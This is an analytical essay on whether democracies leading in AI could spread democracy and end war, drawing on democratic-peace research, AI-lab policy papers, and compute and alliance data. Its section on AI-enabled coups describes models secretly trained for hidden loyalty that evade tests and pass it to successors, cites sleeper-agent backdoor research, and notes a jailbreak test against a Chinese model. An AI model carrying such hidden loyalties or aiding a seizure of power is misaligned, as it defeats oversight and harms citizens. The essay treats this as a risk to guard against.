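# Universal democratic peace through an AI-empowered coalition of democracies

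## The argument and the research it draws on

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed that democracies should form a coalition, get ahead of autocracies in AI, and use the advantage to spread democratic government. Decades earlier, political scientists working on unrelated questions had found that democracies almost never fight wars against each other. Together, the proposal and the finding form an argument that such a coalition could bring universal peace. The coalition would gain the most advanced AI and use the resulting wealth, military power and means of communication to draw or push the remaining autocracies into democracy. Once every state was a democracy, states would stop going to war, because democracies already keep the peace among themselves.

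In this argument, a democracy chooses its government through free, competitive elections and protects civil liberties, while an autocracy does not. "Peace" means only the absence of war between states, so a peaceful world in this sense could still have civil wars, coups and secret operations by one government against another.

### The democratic peace

Political scientists call the record of peace between democracies the democratic peace. Much of the modern debate about it starts from *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (1983) by the American political scientist Michael Doyle. Doyle counted states as "liberal regimes" if they had four institutions: equal legal standing and civil rights for citizens, government by a representative legislature that answers to no foreign power, private property, and an economy that runs mainly on supply and demand. About 30 percent of men had to have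 the vote or be able to earn it, for example by paying a tax, and women had to get the vote within a generation of demanding it. The legislature needed real influence over policy, the representative government had to control the army and foreign affairs, and the regime had to have lasted at least three years.

That is a low bar by present standards, but a much higher one would leave almost no nineteenth-century democracies to study. Doyle counted three liberal regimes in the eighteenth century (some Swiss cantons, revolutionary France until 1795, and the United States north of the Mason-Dixon line), eight between 1800 and 1850, 13 between 1850 and 1900, 29 between 1900 and 1945, and 49 from 1945 to about 1980. Later researchers have mostly used numerical scales. In a 2026 course text, Williams lists the Polity index and the V-Dem polyarchy index among them; they measure different aspects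 of democracy but generally correlate with one another.

Whether the democratic peace finding holds can depend on which states count as democracies. Doyle himself calls Imperial Germany in 1914 a difficult case. All men could vote for its parliament, the Reichstag, and the state generally respected its citizens' legal rights. But the emperor appointed the chancellor, commanded the army directly and took an active part in foreign policy, and a defeat in the Reichstag did not remove the government. Doyle therefore treated Germany as liberal in domestic matters but not in foreign ones. If it were counted as a democracy outright, the First World War would be a war between democracies. His distinction is reasonable, because the theory concerns governments that answer to their citizens when they choose war and the German government did not, but he made it knowing how the war had gone.

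War also needs a threshold, and the standard one comes from the Correlates of War project, which catalogues wars since 1816. It requires sustained combat between organized armed forces that kills at least 1,000 people in battle within twelve months, so a border clash with 300 dead does not count. For wars with many participants, the project's *COW War Data, 1816–2007* treats two states as having fought each other only if each of them either lost at least 100 soldiers in battles with the other or sent at least 1,000 troops into those battles. Britain declared war on democratic Finland in December 1941 because Finland was fighting the Soviet Union alongside Germany, but British and Finnish forces hardly met, so the two countries were not at war under this rule.

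Doyle also left out civil war and covert intervention. He excluded civil war because people who could live as neighbours across a border may become fierce enemies when they have to share one state. His example of covert intervention, the secret US effort to destabilize the elected government of Salvador Allende in Chile, is somewhat awkward for the theory. Doyle finds it significant that liberal governments do not pursue such operations as open policy, though that distinction might matter less to Chileans.

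Researchers count pairs of states, called dyads, because Doyle's finding is about how democracies behave toward each other, not whether they are peaceful in general. Democracies have fought numerous wars against states that were not liberal, and not all of those wars were defensive. Counting how often each country goes to war would therefore miss the pattern. Researchers have to compare pairs of democracies, pairs of autocracies, and mixed pairs, usually year by year.

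Counting pairs also shows why the goal is democracy in every state rather than most. A world of *n* states contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If there are 200 states and half are democracies, 4,950 of the 19,900 pairs are pairs of democracies and 10,000 are mixed. The democratic peace then covers only about a quarter of all pairs, while about half are mixed pairs, in which democracies have a long record of fighting. Making the other hundred states democratic would about quadruple the number of pairs it covers.

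Doyle went through a list of the international wars fought between 1816 and 1980 and concluded that "constitutionally secure liberal states" had not yet fought one another. He called the evidence preliminary and warned against thinking such a war impossible. The qualifier "constitutionally secure" excludes the war between Peru and Ecuador. Both were liberal at the time, but they fought within one to three years of the start of each liberal regime, which Doyle thought too soon for liberal habits to have taken hold. Another possible exception is the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, in which Lebanon seems to have sent a flight of jets into Israel. Israel repulsed them, and Lebanon did nothing more.

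Doyle put as much weight on the wars that did not happen. Britain came to the brink of war with the Northern states during the American Civil War, over shipping rights and the blockade of Southern cotton, but did not fight. France and Britain settled their colonial standoff at Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898 without fighting. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria at the start of 1914 but later joined France and Britain. When a world war forced states to choose sides, the liberal ones ended up together, and Doyle thought this was politically more significant than the statistics.

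Doyle bases his explanation on rights. Citizens of a liberal state have a right to liberty, so a state that represents them has a right to independence, and other liberal states recognize that right because their own has the same basis. Trade, travel and scholarly exchange then give each side something to lose. On this account, an autocracy gets less respect because it cannot claim to speak for its citizens. In *Liberal internationalism*, an essay on the Nobel Prize website, Doyle later wrote that liberal states keep a separate peace with each other but are also "prone to make war". This is awkward for the argument about AI, because the proposed coalition would be dealing with autocracies throughout the transition, and the democratic peace offers no protection in that period.

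Doyle also rejected rival explanations. Realists, who trace war to the lack of any authority above states, would expect prudent rulers to keep the peace when it serves their interests. But striking first is sometimes prudent, and prudence doesn't explain why peace should hold for a century and a half among liberal states crowded together in western Europe. Similarity between societies doesn't explain it either, since feudal lords fought each other constantly, communist states fought each other in East Asia in the 1970s, and nationalist military dictatorships did so in the 1930s. Weapons can't be the reason, because the balance between attack and defence shifted several times while the peace persisted, and it persisted only among liberal states.

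A more basic worry is that almost no pair of states is at war in any given year, so a small group of states could avoid war with each other for decades by luck. Doyle agrees that wars are rare but replies that the absence of war over nearly two hundred years, between neighbours as well as distant states, "has some significance". The modest wording is right, because his early evidence is thin. Eight regimes make 28 pairs, 13 make 78 and 49 make 1,176, and these are upper limits because the regimes in each period did not all exist at once. Most of the evidence therefore comes from after 1945. Many democracies were by then also rich, traded heavily with each other and were allied with the United States against the Soviet Union, and any of these facts might have kept the peace even if democracy had no effect.

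Statisticians call such a hidden common cause a confounder. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Imai and Lo (2021) asked how strong a confounder would have to be to account for the link between democracy and peace. Suppose, for example, that cigarettes were harmless and a gene made people both smoke and develop lung cancer. If smokers get the disease ten times as often as others, the gene would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers to explain the gap alone. Imai and Lo applied similar reasoning to conflict between pairs of states. They found that a confounder would have to be 47 times more prevalent in pairs of democracies than in other pairs to overturn the association. By their measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

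This is strong evidence against the suspicion that some overlooked factor explains the whole pattern, but it doesn't show what about democracy keeps the peace. Williams describes the pattern as well supported but its cause as disputed. Some researchers credit accountability to voters or shared norms, while others credit economic ties, an idea known as the capitalist peace. The cause matters for the AI argument. If elections make leaders cautious, a country that adopts real elections also gains the peace. But if the peace comes from decades of trade and mutual investment that happened to accompany democracy, a newly democratic state might hold elections and still be as dangerous to its neighbours as before. Imai and Lo's figure also describes a world that has always included autocracies, and no statistical test on that record can show directly how a world without them would behave.

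### Six steps from an AI lead to universal peace

Several claims lie between "democracies should lead in AI" and "states stop going to war". In order, they are:

1. Democracies gain the lead in AI capability, computing power and use, and they remain democracies while they hold it.
2. The lead gives them leverage: they can change what other governments do by offering benefits or threatening costs.
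3. The remaining autocracies become democracies, whether through bargains with the coalition, through uncensored information that reaches their citizens, or through force.
4. The new democracies last and do not revert to autocracy.
5. Peace between democracies still holds when every state is one.
6. A federation of free states, the league of republics that Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795, makes the peace secure.

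The full argument is a reconstruction. None of the writers on AI discussed below has defended all of it, and its early and late steps mostly have different supporters. It is still worth setting out, because "eternal peace through democratic AI" is a tempting idea, and someone can loosely believe it for a long time without noticing how much it assumes.

The federation may not belong on the list of conditions, because if peace among democracies sustains itself, a league only adds insurance. The list also omits a condition that AI researchers would put first, which is that the coalition stays in control of the AI it builds. The physicist Max Tegmark makes this objection in *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to the coalition strategy. He expects developers to build AI that matches humans at essentially all cognitive tasks before anyone knows how to control it. He therefore calls the contest a "suicide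 race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. If he is right, the argument fails before its first step, regardless of the political science.

### Who has claimed what

The writers differ mainly in how far they take the argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes only its early steps. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay series from June 2024, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of a year or two could be enough. He wants an American-led alliance of democracies to hold that lead for the sake of survival and safety, because it would give the alliance time to slow down at dangerous moments.

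Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would offer China and other adversaries a deal in which they accept limits on dangerous AI and receive AI's peaceful benefits, along with the coalition's guarantee of "noninterference in their affairs". A Chinese government that signed could remain an autocracy indefinitely. He says that he believes in freedom and democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and he hopes to see radically different ones flourish, so his case does not rest on democracies having better values.

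Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude AI models, takes a similarly limited position. The company wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese laboratories, chiefly by closing loopholes in controls on advanced chips. The lead would let democracies write the rules for AI and obtain "favorable terms with authoritarian states". In the paper's optimistic scenario for 2028, Washington uses its leverage to get Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but not to get free elections in China. The closest the company comes to that goal is hoping that the leading AI systems, having been shaped by democratic values, will make it harder for authoritarian states to violate rights and liberties.

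Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone further under his own name in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. In its fourth part he sets out what he calls an "entente strategy", and in a footnote he credits a forthcoming paper from the research organization RAND with roughly the same idea. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage, even a temporary one, in AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI, so that more and more countries side with it.

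Amodei writes that, if all goes well, the outcome could be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and the phrase alludes to Francis Fukuyama, the American political scientist who argued in 1989 that liberal democracy had outlasted its ideological rivals and might be the final form of human government. Fukuyama meant that no better system remained to be found, not that events would cease. Amodei writes that the final triumph of liberal democracy "hasn't happened yet". He also recalls that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalize China, and that it did not.

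Amodei expects little from the technology alone, a point that people quoting his "eternal 1991" line tend to leave out. He sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI structurally favours democracy and peace in the way he thinks it favours health. AI improves propaganda and surveillance, which are both tools of autocrats. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". His optimism depends on democracies controlling the most powerful AI. They might then open channels of information that autocracies cannot block, which, along with rising living standards, might gradually tilt countries toward democracy from within.

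In the essay, Amodei asks the coalition's worst adversaries to give up competing with democracies. This is a demand about foreign policy; he expects any change of regime to come later and from inside. In the section titled "Peace and governance", he mentions a "very loose" historical trend toward democracy and peace but does not argue that democracies keep peace with each other. The reconstruction therefore has to rely on Doyle and his successors for the claim that a democratic world would be peaceful.

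Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, turned the hope into a plan. Anders Corr publishes the *Journal of Political Risk*, where the article appeared in January of that year. As he reads the strategy, the coalition first offers China the benefits of AI in exchange for ending its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI then defeats China's censorship, and Chinese citizens, better informed about democracy, build a movement strong enough to win reforms. Corr himself proposes also offering the benefits in exchange for democratic reforms, before the censorship has fallen. He thinks this "would not be much more of an ask", given how valuable the benefits would be.

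This is the clearest statement of voluntary democratization through AI in the group, though it comes from a commentator, Corr, and not from Amodei. Corr also assumes more than Amodei, who speaks of a clear advantage that may be temporary. Corr's plan requires the democracies to hold a monopoly on the most powerful AI, and that AI to bring benefits he himself calls unimaginable. He grants that the plan may sound unlikely. The article is weakest where it suggests that reforms would be little harder for a government than nonaggression. Holding free elections could remove a government from office, and perhaps deprive its members of their liberty, whereas ceasing to threaten Taiwan would not.

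Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as the sequel to the earlier essay. The tone is darker, and he now writes that democracies dominant in AI could "contain" autocracies and limit their totalitarian abuses of the technology. He supports helping democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which goes beyond opening channels of information. He also ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second, behind only the Chinese Communist Party, on his list of actors who might misuse AI to seize power, because tools that need few operators could get around the safeguards that stop a government from turning on its own citizens.

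The same essay contains the sentence closest to the universal claim. Amodei first proposes an international taboo on the worst uses of AI by governments. He then describes a stronger position, that "autocracy is simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. He presents this as a possible view and says that the AI age "could" lead to it. Taken at full strength, it is a reason to want every autocracy gone, but it includes no method for ending them. He bases it on repression within states rather than war between them.

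The writers on AI cover the first two steps well and the third in part. None of them gives much support to the idea that the new democracies would last. In an "eternal 1991", democracies are more powerful than their rivals, but particular countries could still slip back into autocracy. The last two steps belong to political science and philosophy. Some people may believe more than they publish. Tegmark reports that some in American and allied circles privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", but a critic's account of private talk is weak evidence, and neither phrase suggests much interest in making China democratic.

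### How the probabilities combine

An argument in steps is less certain than any one of its steps, and by more than most people expect. Suppose someone judges each of the six to be 80 percent likely, given that the earlier ones have come true. That person finds every part of the argument convincing. The probability of the whole is the product

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5) = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

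or about 26 percent. To make the conclusion as likely as not, each step would have to reach 89 percent, and a 90 percent conclusion takes steps of about 98 percent. One bad link does similar damage: five steps at 95 percent and a single one at 30 percent give 23 percent. Someone who drops the federation as unnecessary and keeps the other five at 80 percent gets 33.

Each step's probability has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true, because success at one step can make another more or less likely. A lead large enough to move China is also large enough to tempt the coalition's own leaders, so success with leverage may come with a higher risk at home. New democracies, on the other hand, may be more likely to last while a strong coalition supports them. If someone rates each of the six steps separately at 80 percent, ignoring these connections, the probability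 that all six occur could be anywhere from zero to 80 percent.

The 80 percent figure is an illustration, and it may be too high for the democratization step, which requires every remaining autocracy to become democratic. If 80 autocracies remained and each independently had a 99 percent chance of becoming democratic, the chance that all of them did would be about 45 percent. Transitions are not independent and have tended to come in waves. But the dependence also helps some autocracies hold out, since an autocrat who watches neighbouring regimes fall learns what to guard against.

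The effort could be worthwhile even if some states remained autocracies. In the world of 200 states with 100 democracies, suppose the coalition turned 50 of the autocracies into democracies and then stalled. Pairs of democracies would rise from a quarter of all pairs to 56 percent. Whether that world would have fewer wars depends also on what happened in the 7,500 remaining mixed pairs, but the coalition could reduce war without reaching the end of the chain, though the peace would not be universal.

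Peace might also come from something other than the spread of democracy, with autocracies still in place. Doyle noticed that the newly independent states of Africa, few of which were on his list of liberal regimes, had mostly tolerated one another for some twenty years, with exceptions such as Tanzania's invasion of Uganda. Many observers had expected a scramble to redraw the borders. Aschenbrenner's deal would rest on American superiority and a promise of noninterference. Tegmark hopes that the United States and China will each adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, then coordinate them, and grow rich without either one dominating.

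The 26 percent therefore covers only one path to lasting peace. If *q* is the chance of lasting peace when the chain fails, the total is 0.26 + 0.74*q*, or about 34 percent when *q* is 10 percent. But *q* may itself depend on whether democracies try. A government that believes a coalition means to end its rule has less reason to accept limits on its weapons or its AI, and Tegmark expects the strategy to make a Chinese race effort almost certain. If peace by other routes had a 30 percent chance when nobody attempted the chain, and the attempt cut this to 10 percent, then trying would raise the chance of universal peace only from 30 percent to 34 percent, even if each of the six steps had an 80 percent chance of success.

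## Whether democracies would hold the AI lead and remain democracies

American companies make the most capable AI models, but their lead over Chinese companies is much shorter than the coalition strategy calls for. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. In May 2026 it put American models "at least several months ahead" and called such estimates uncertain. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from the policies it recommends, so outside measurements deserve more weight.

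### How large the lead is

Most outside measurements compare closed models, available only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models come from China, so the comparison gives a rough idea of the gap between the United States and China. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the open-weight leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points on an index designed for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368.

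The figure depends partly on the date. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day for every day without a better open model. Other tests give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task the models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap in hacking and cyber defence, skills that may matter more to a coalition that wants military superiority.

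These lags are all well short of a year, and Anthropic's target is four to eight times the lag Raschka measured. Unreleased models could make the true gap larger or smaller. Raschka points out that American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, but Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have also begun to keep their best models closed.

The American lead is much larger in computing power, or compute. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centers, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the power capacity of four buildings at 286 megawatts from the cooling units visible in satellite images, since the heat a building can shed limits the power its chips can draw. From Huawei's chip sales, they inferred that the three buildings already running hold about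 113,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. The estimate for the Chinese site ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Estimates of chip production support the same conclusion as the single site, which could mislead on its own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI, the research group that published both studies, expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, the fast memory that AI chips need, and will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these make a gap of about a hundredfold.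 Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

China looks closer to the United States when AI capacity is measured by electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States. But these figures don't account for chip performance. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei's 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 each have two and a half times as much as the H100.

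### What could widen the lead or close it

Chinese laboratories trail by only a few months despite China's shortage of compute. Anthropic says that they have world-class researchers, but that they have stayed close mainly through two workarounds.

One is access to American chips. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips they aren't allowed to buy, because US export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use from abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

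The other workaround is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs in bulk. Distillation lets a laboratory follow cheaply, since somebody else has paid for the research, but it can't put that laboratory ahead. A coalition that closed off both workarounds might well see its lead grow.

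AI itself could widen the gap further by doing AI research. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and that models might be able to build their successors without human help within one to two years. A developer would then need chips both to train its models and to run the AI researchers that improve them. Suppose a follower starts three months behind and, because it can run fewer AI researchers, takes twelve months to build the next generation of models while the leader takes six. The gap would grow to nine months.

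Even a constant lead would matter more as progress speeds up. A three-month lead would make the leader about 19 percent better at a capability that doubles every year, and twice as good at one that doubles every three months.

Whether the lead compounds like this depends on how well the leader can keep its work to itself. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories already use American models to speed up their own research, so the leader's progress also helps the follower. Stealing a model's weights would help the follower more, because it would close the capability gap at once, though the thief would still need chips to run the model. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the laboratories' security could not stop a determined state. Openly released weights have a similar effect. If the best open model is three months behind the best closed one, every autocracy with enough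 chips can have near-frontier AI, even without researchers of its own.

The United States could also lose part of its lead by selling advanced chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if China received three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, its own chipmakers could not match that amount of computing power before 2028, and perhaps not before 2029. The lead in compute therefore depends on export policy as well as engineering, and a new president can change export policy quickly.

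### Who belongs to the coalition

No existing organization matches the alliance that Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe. The closest is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists seven founding signatories in December 2025 (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and 25 signatories by August 2026. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the European Union signed as a bloc.

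The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which rates political systems from surveys of country experts, classes at least six of the 25 signatories as autocracies. It rates Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as closed autocracies, which do not choose their chief executive through multiparty elections. It rates India, Singapore, Kazakhstan and El Salvador as electoral autocracies, which hold such elections but not freely or fairly enough to count as democracies. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, rates some of these states more favorably. In its 2025 ratings, 17 of the 25 signatories are Free, five are Partly Free (India, Singapore, El Salvador, Paraguay and the Philippines) and three are Not Free (Kazakhstan, Qatar and the Emirates).

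The group that signed a further agreement in November 2026 is even less democratic. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories, and V-Dem classifies four of them (India, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates) as autocracies. This is unsurprising in an alliance for supply chains. The original declaration, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025), opens with a commitment to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". The Gulf states have cheap energy and money to invest, and Washington has admitted them without asking for elections. Kazakhstan and Singapore have also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the rival body that China promotes.

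The members also decide little together. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, calls the arrangement "very flexible" and a "two-way street" in IANS's *AI security* (2026). The November agreement sets up five working groups, on subjects such as investment and the security of production chains, but Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation without the legal obligations of a treaty. No member has a vote on what an American laboratory trains or whom it serves. The US government decides which American chips can be exported, and a few US companies decide who can use the models.

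The allies have some power because they make things that the United States cannot yet replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch government could slow American AI as well as Chinese AI by refusing an export licence. But the Netherlands takes part in Pax Silica without having signed, and Taiwan is only an observer. Their power is therefore a possible veto that would be damaging to use, and it falls short of a share in the decisions. For now the United States and its companies hold the lead, so whether democracies hold it depends mostly on whether the United States remains a democracy.

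### Democratic decline inside the coalition

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, which covers events through 2025, no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than fifty years. V-Dem defines a liberal democracy as one with free elections and with courts and a legislature that effectively restrain the executive. The United States fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries on V-Dem's liberal democracy index in a single year, mostly because Congress restrained the president less and civil liberties weakened. V-Dem still classifies it as an electoral democracy. Freedom House recorded a milder decline, lowering the American score by three points to 81 out of 100 and keeping the country in its Free category.

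The United States therefore still meets the argument's definition of a democracy. But its decline has been in the checks on the executive, which would have to stop a president from misusing very powerful AI. Other members have similar problems. V-Dem has classed India as an autocracy since 2017, and it took Israel off its list of liberal democracies after the government tried to weaken the courts in 2023.

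The lead may also have to last for a long time. If persuading the remaining autocracies took thirty years, and the leading state had a 1 percent chance each year of ceasing to be a democracy, it would have about a 26 percent chance of doing so at some point in that period. The 1 percent rate is only an illustration, and AI could make the real rate higher.

### How AI could let a few people seize power

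Anyone who wants to overturn a democracy by force has so far needed many people to cooperate. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, another founding member of Pax Silica, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down within hours. When South Korea's Constitutional Court later removed Yoon, it attributed the vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

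Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers, analysts and officials more cheaply, governments will be tempted to hand that work over, and a leader would no longer need thousands of people to go along with an order. The outcome would then depend on whom the AI systems obey. A head of state could openly insist on military AI that follows the chain of command to the top, with no exception for illegal orders. The half-hearted obedience seen in Korea would disappear unless somebody had designed the systems to refuse such orders.

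A model's loyalty could also be secret. A few people at an AI company, or someone who had broken into it, could train a model to serve them while it behaved normally in tests. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the armed forces might deploy the result without knowing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly only when a certain trigger appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This is far from showing that a model could conceal a political plot over several generations, but it makes the idea harder to dismiss.

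The third danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe is exclusive access. If AI research speeds up sharply, one laboratory's leaders, or the officials who supervise them, might for some months have systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. They could use these systems to plan a coup, build their own military strength, or gradually dismantle checks and balances under cover of law. This is a particular problem for the coalition strategy, which aims to create such a gap between the leader and everyone else. The gap may put courts, legislatures and voters at a disadvantage as well as foreign rivals.

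Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules that forbid AI systems to assist in a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems at the same time. Military AI that refuses illegal orders would restore a check much like the one that individual soldiers' consciences provide. These limits would be hard to adopt in time, because the people who would have to accept them stand to gain power without them.

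### Amodei's limits and the dispute with the Pentagon

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposes limits on democratic governments as well as autocratic ones. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He would completely ban mass surveillance of a country's own citizens and mass propaganda aimed at them. He considers fully autonomous weapons and AI that makes strategic decisions harder cases, because a democracy may need them to defend itself. He asks for strict oversight of both because they need so few operators. He also suggests new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, because existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with information that people reveal in public.

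Within weeks his own company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over two of these limits. The Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to be free to use the company's Claude AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures against Anthropic, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel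 designation.

The Pentagon's position was more reasonable than the punishment. An elected government answers to voters and a company's chief executive doesn't, so there is a real case that laws, not a supplier's terms of service, should decide what an army may do. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit where the law has not caught up with AI, which is why Amodei wants new laws. The episode gives mixed support to his proposals. A company refused despite serious consequences, and a court restrained the government for a time. But the government could turn to a competitor within hours, so one company's refusal limits only the use of its own models. OpenAI said that its agreement ruled out the same two uses, though it accepted the Pentagon's wording about lawful purposes.

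### Whether racing for the lead risks losing control of AI

Amodei's limits and the proposals against coups all assume that AI systems do what some human wants. Tegmark challenges this assumption when he calls the contest a "suicide race". Racing makes a loss of control more likely, because each competitor has a reason to skip precautions that would let the other pull ahead. If nobody controls a system, it makes no difference whether a democracy built it.

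Supporters of the strategy reply that a large lead allows the leader to be cautious. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race will release models faster and test them less, and that governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese laboratories would be less careful leaders. Only three of the top 13 Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures concern misuse by people rather than loss of control, but they are some evidence of how careful the companies are.

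The reply is sound only if the coalition has a long lead, which it doesn't yet have. If a new model needs six extra months of safety work, a developer 12 months ahead can do it and still lead by six months, while a developer three months ahead falls behind halfway through. Months spent on safety shorten the lead, so the coalition can't also use them as leverage over autocracies. In the years before the lead reaches 12 months, the race is close and Tegmark's objection applies in full.

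The value of a lead depends on how hard AI systems are to control. Amodei agrees that they are "unpredictable and difficult to control" and calls the danger real, but he rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. If he is right and the remaining problems could be solved with a year of careful work, a lead of 12 to 24 months could be very valuable. If they would take twenty years, no proposed lead is long enough, and only an agreement that includes China would provide enough time.

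A national lead also doesn't protect a company from competitors at home. If the second American company is two months behind the first, the first can't stop for six months without losing its place, however far behind China is. The government could order all the companies to stop, or merge their work into a single project that moves at its own pace. The merger would help with safety, but it would also give a very small number of people control of the country's strongest AI, which is the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about.

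## How an AI lead would become leverage over autocracies

A coalition of secure democracies with a long AI lead would still have to turn that lead into leverage before it could change how China or Iran is governed. Amodei has published the fullest account of how it could do so.

### The terms of Amodei's bargain

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the coalition uses military superiority as a threat (what Amodei calls the stick) while offering a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to "a wider and wider group of countries" that support its strategy to promote democracy. Each country that joins leaves the remaining adversaries more isolated. Eventually they are better off accepting the offer too, since they would get the benefits and "not fight a superior foe".

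If AI develops as Amodei expects, the stakes are very high. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. His earlier essay describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, which would make them about six times as large after a decade.

In return, adversaries must "give up competing with democracies", a much smaller demand than giving up power. A government could accept the deal, stop threatening its neighbours and leave the most advanced AI to the coalition while continuing to jail its critics.

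Under the 2026 essay's proposal, members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. The coalition would start with democracies, admit less natural partners once they met its standards, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to everyone outside. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so a one-party state could apparently join without holding an election. It would still have to give up AI repression, which might be its best means of staying in power.

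The argument reaches universal democracy only if the coalition also offers the same benefits in exchange for democratic reforms, as Corr proposes. He thinks autocracies might even lift their censorship voluntarily to get these benefits.

### What a ruler would want in exchange for power

A simple model suggests that this further step is expensive. Let *V* be the value a ruler places on holding office, *r* the chance of keeping office after refusing the coalition's offer, and *d* the chance of keeping it after democratizing, when the ruler has to win elections. *B* is what the ruler gains from the deal, and *C* is what refusing costs, for example through isolation or military danger. Accepting is worth *dV* + *B* and refusing is worth *rV* − *C*, so the ruler accepts if

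*B* + *C* ≥ (*r* − *d*)*V*.

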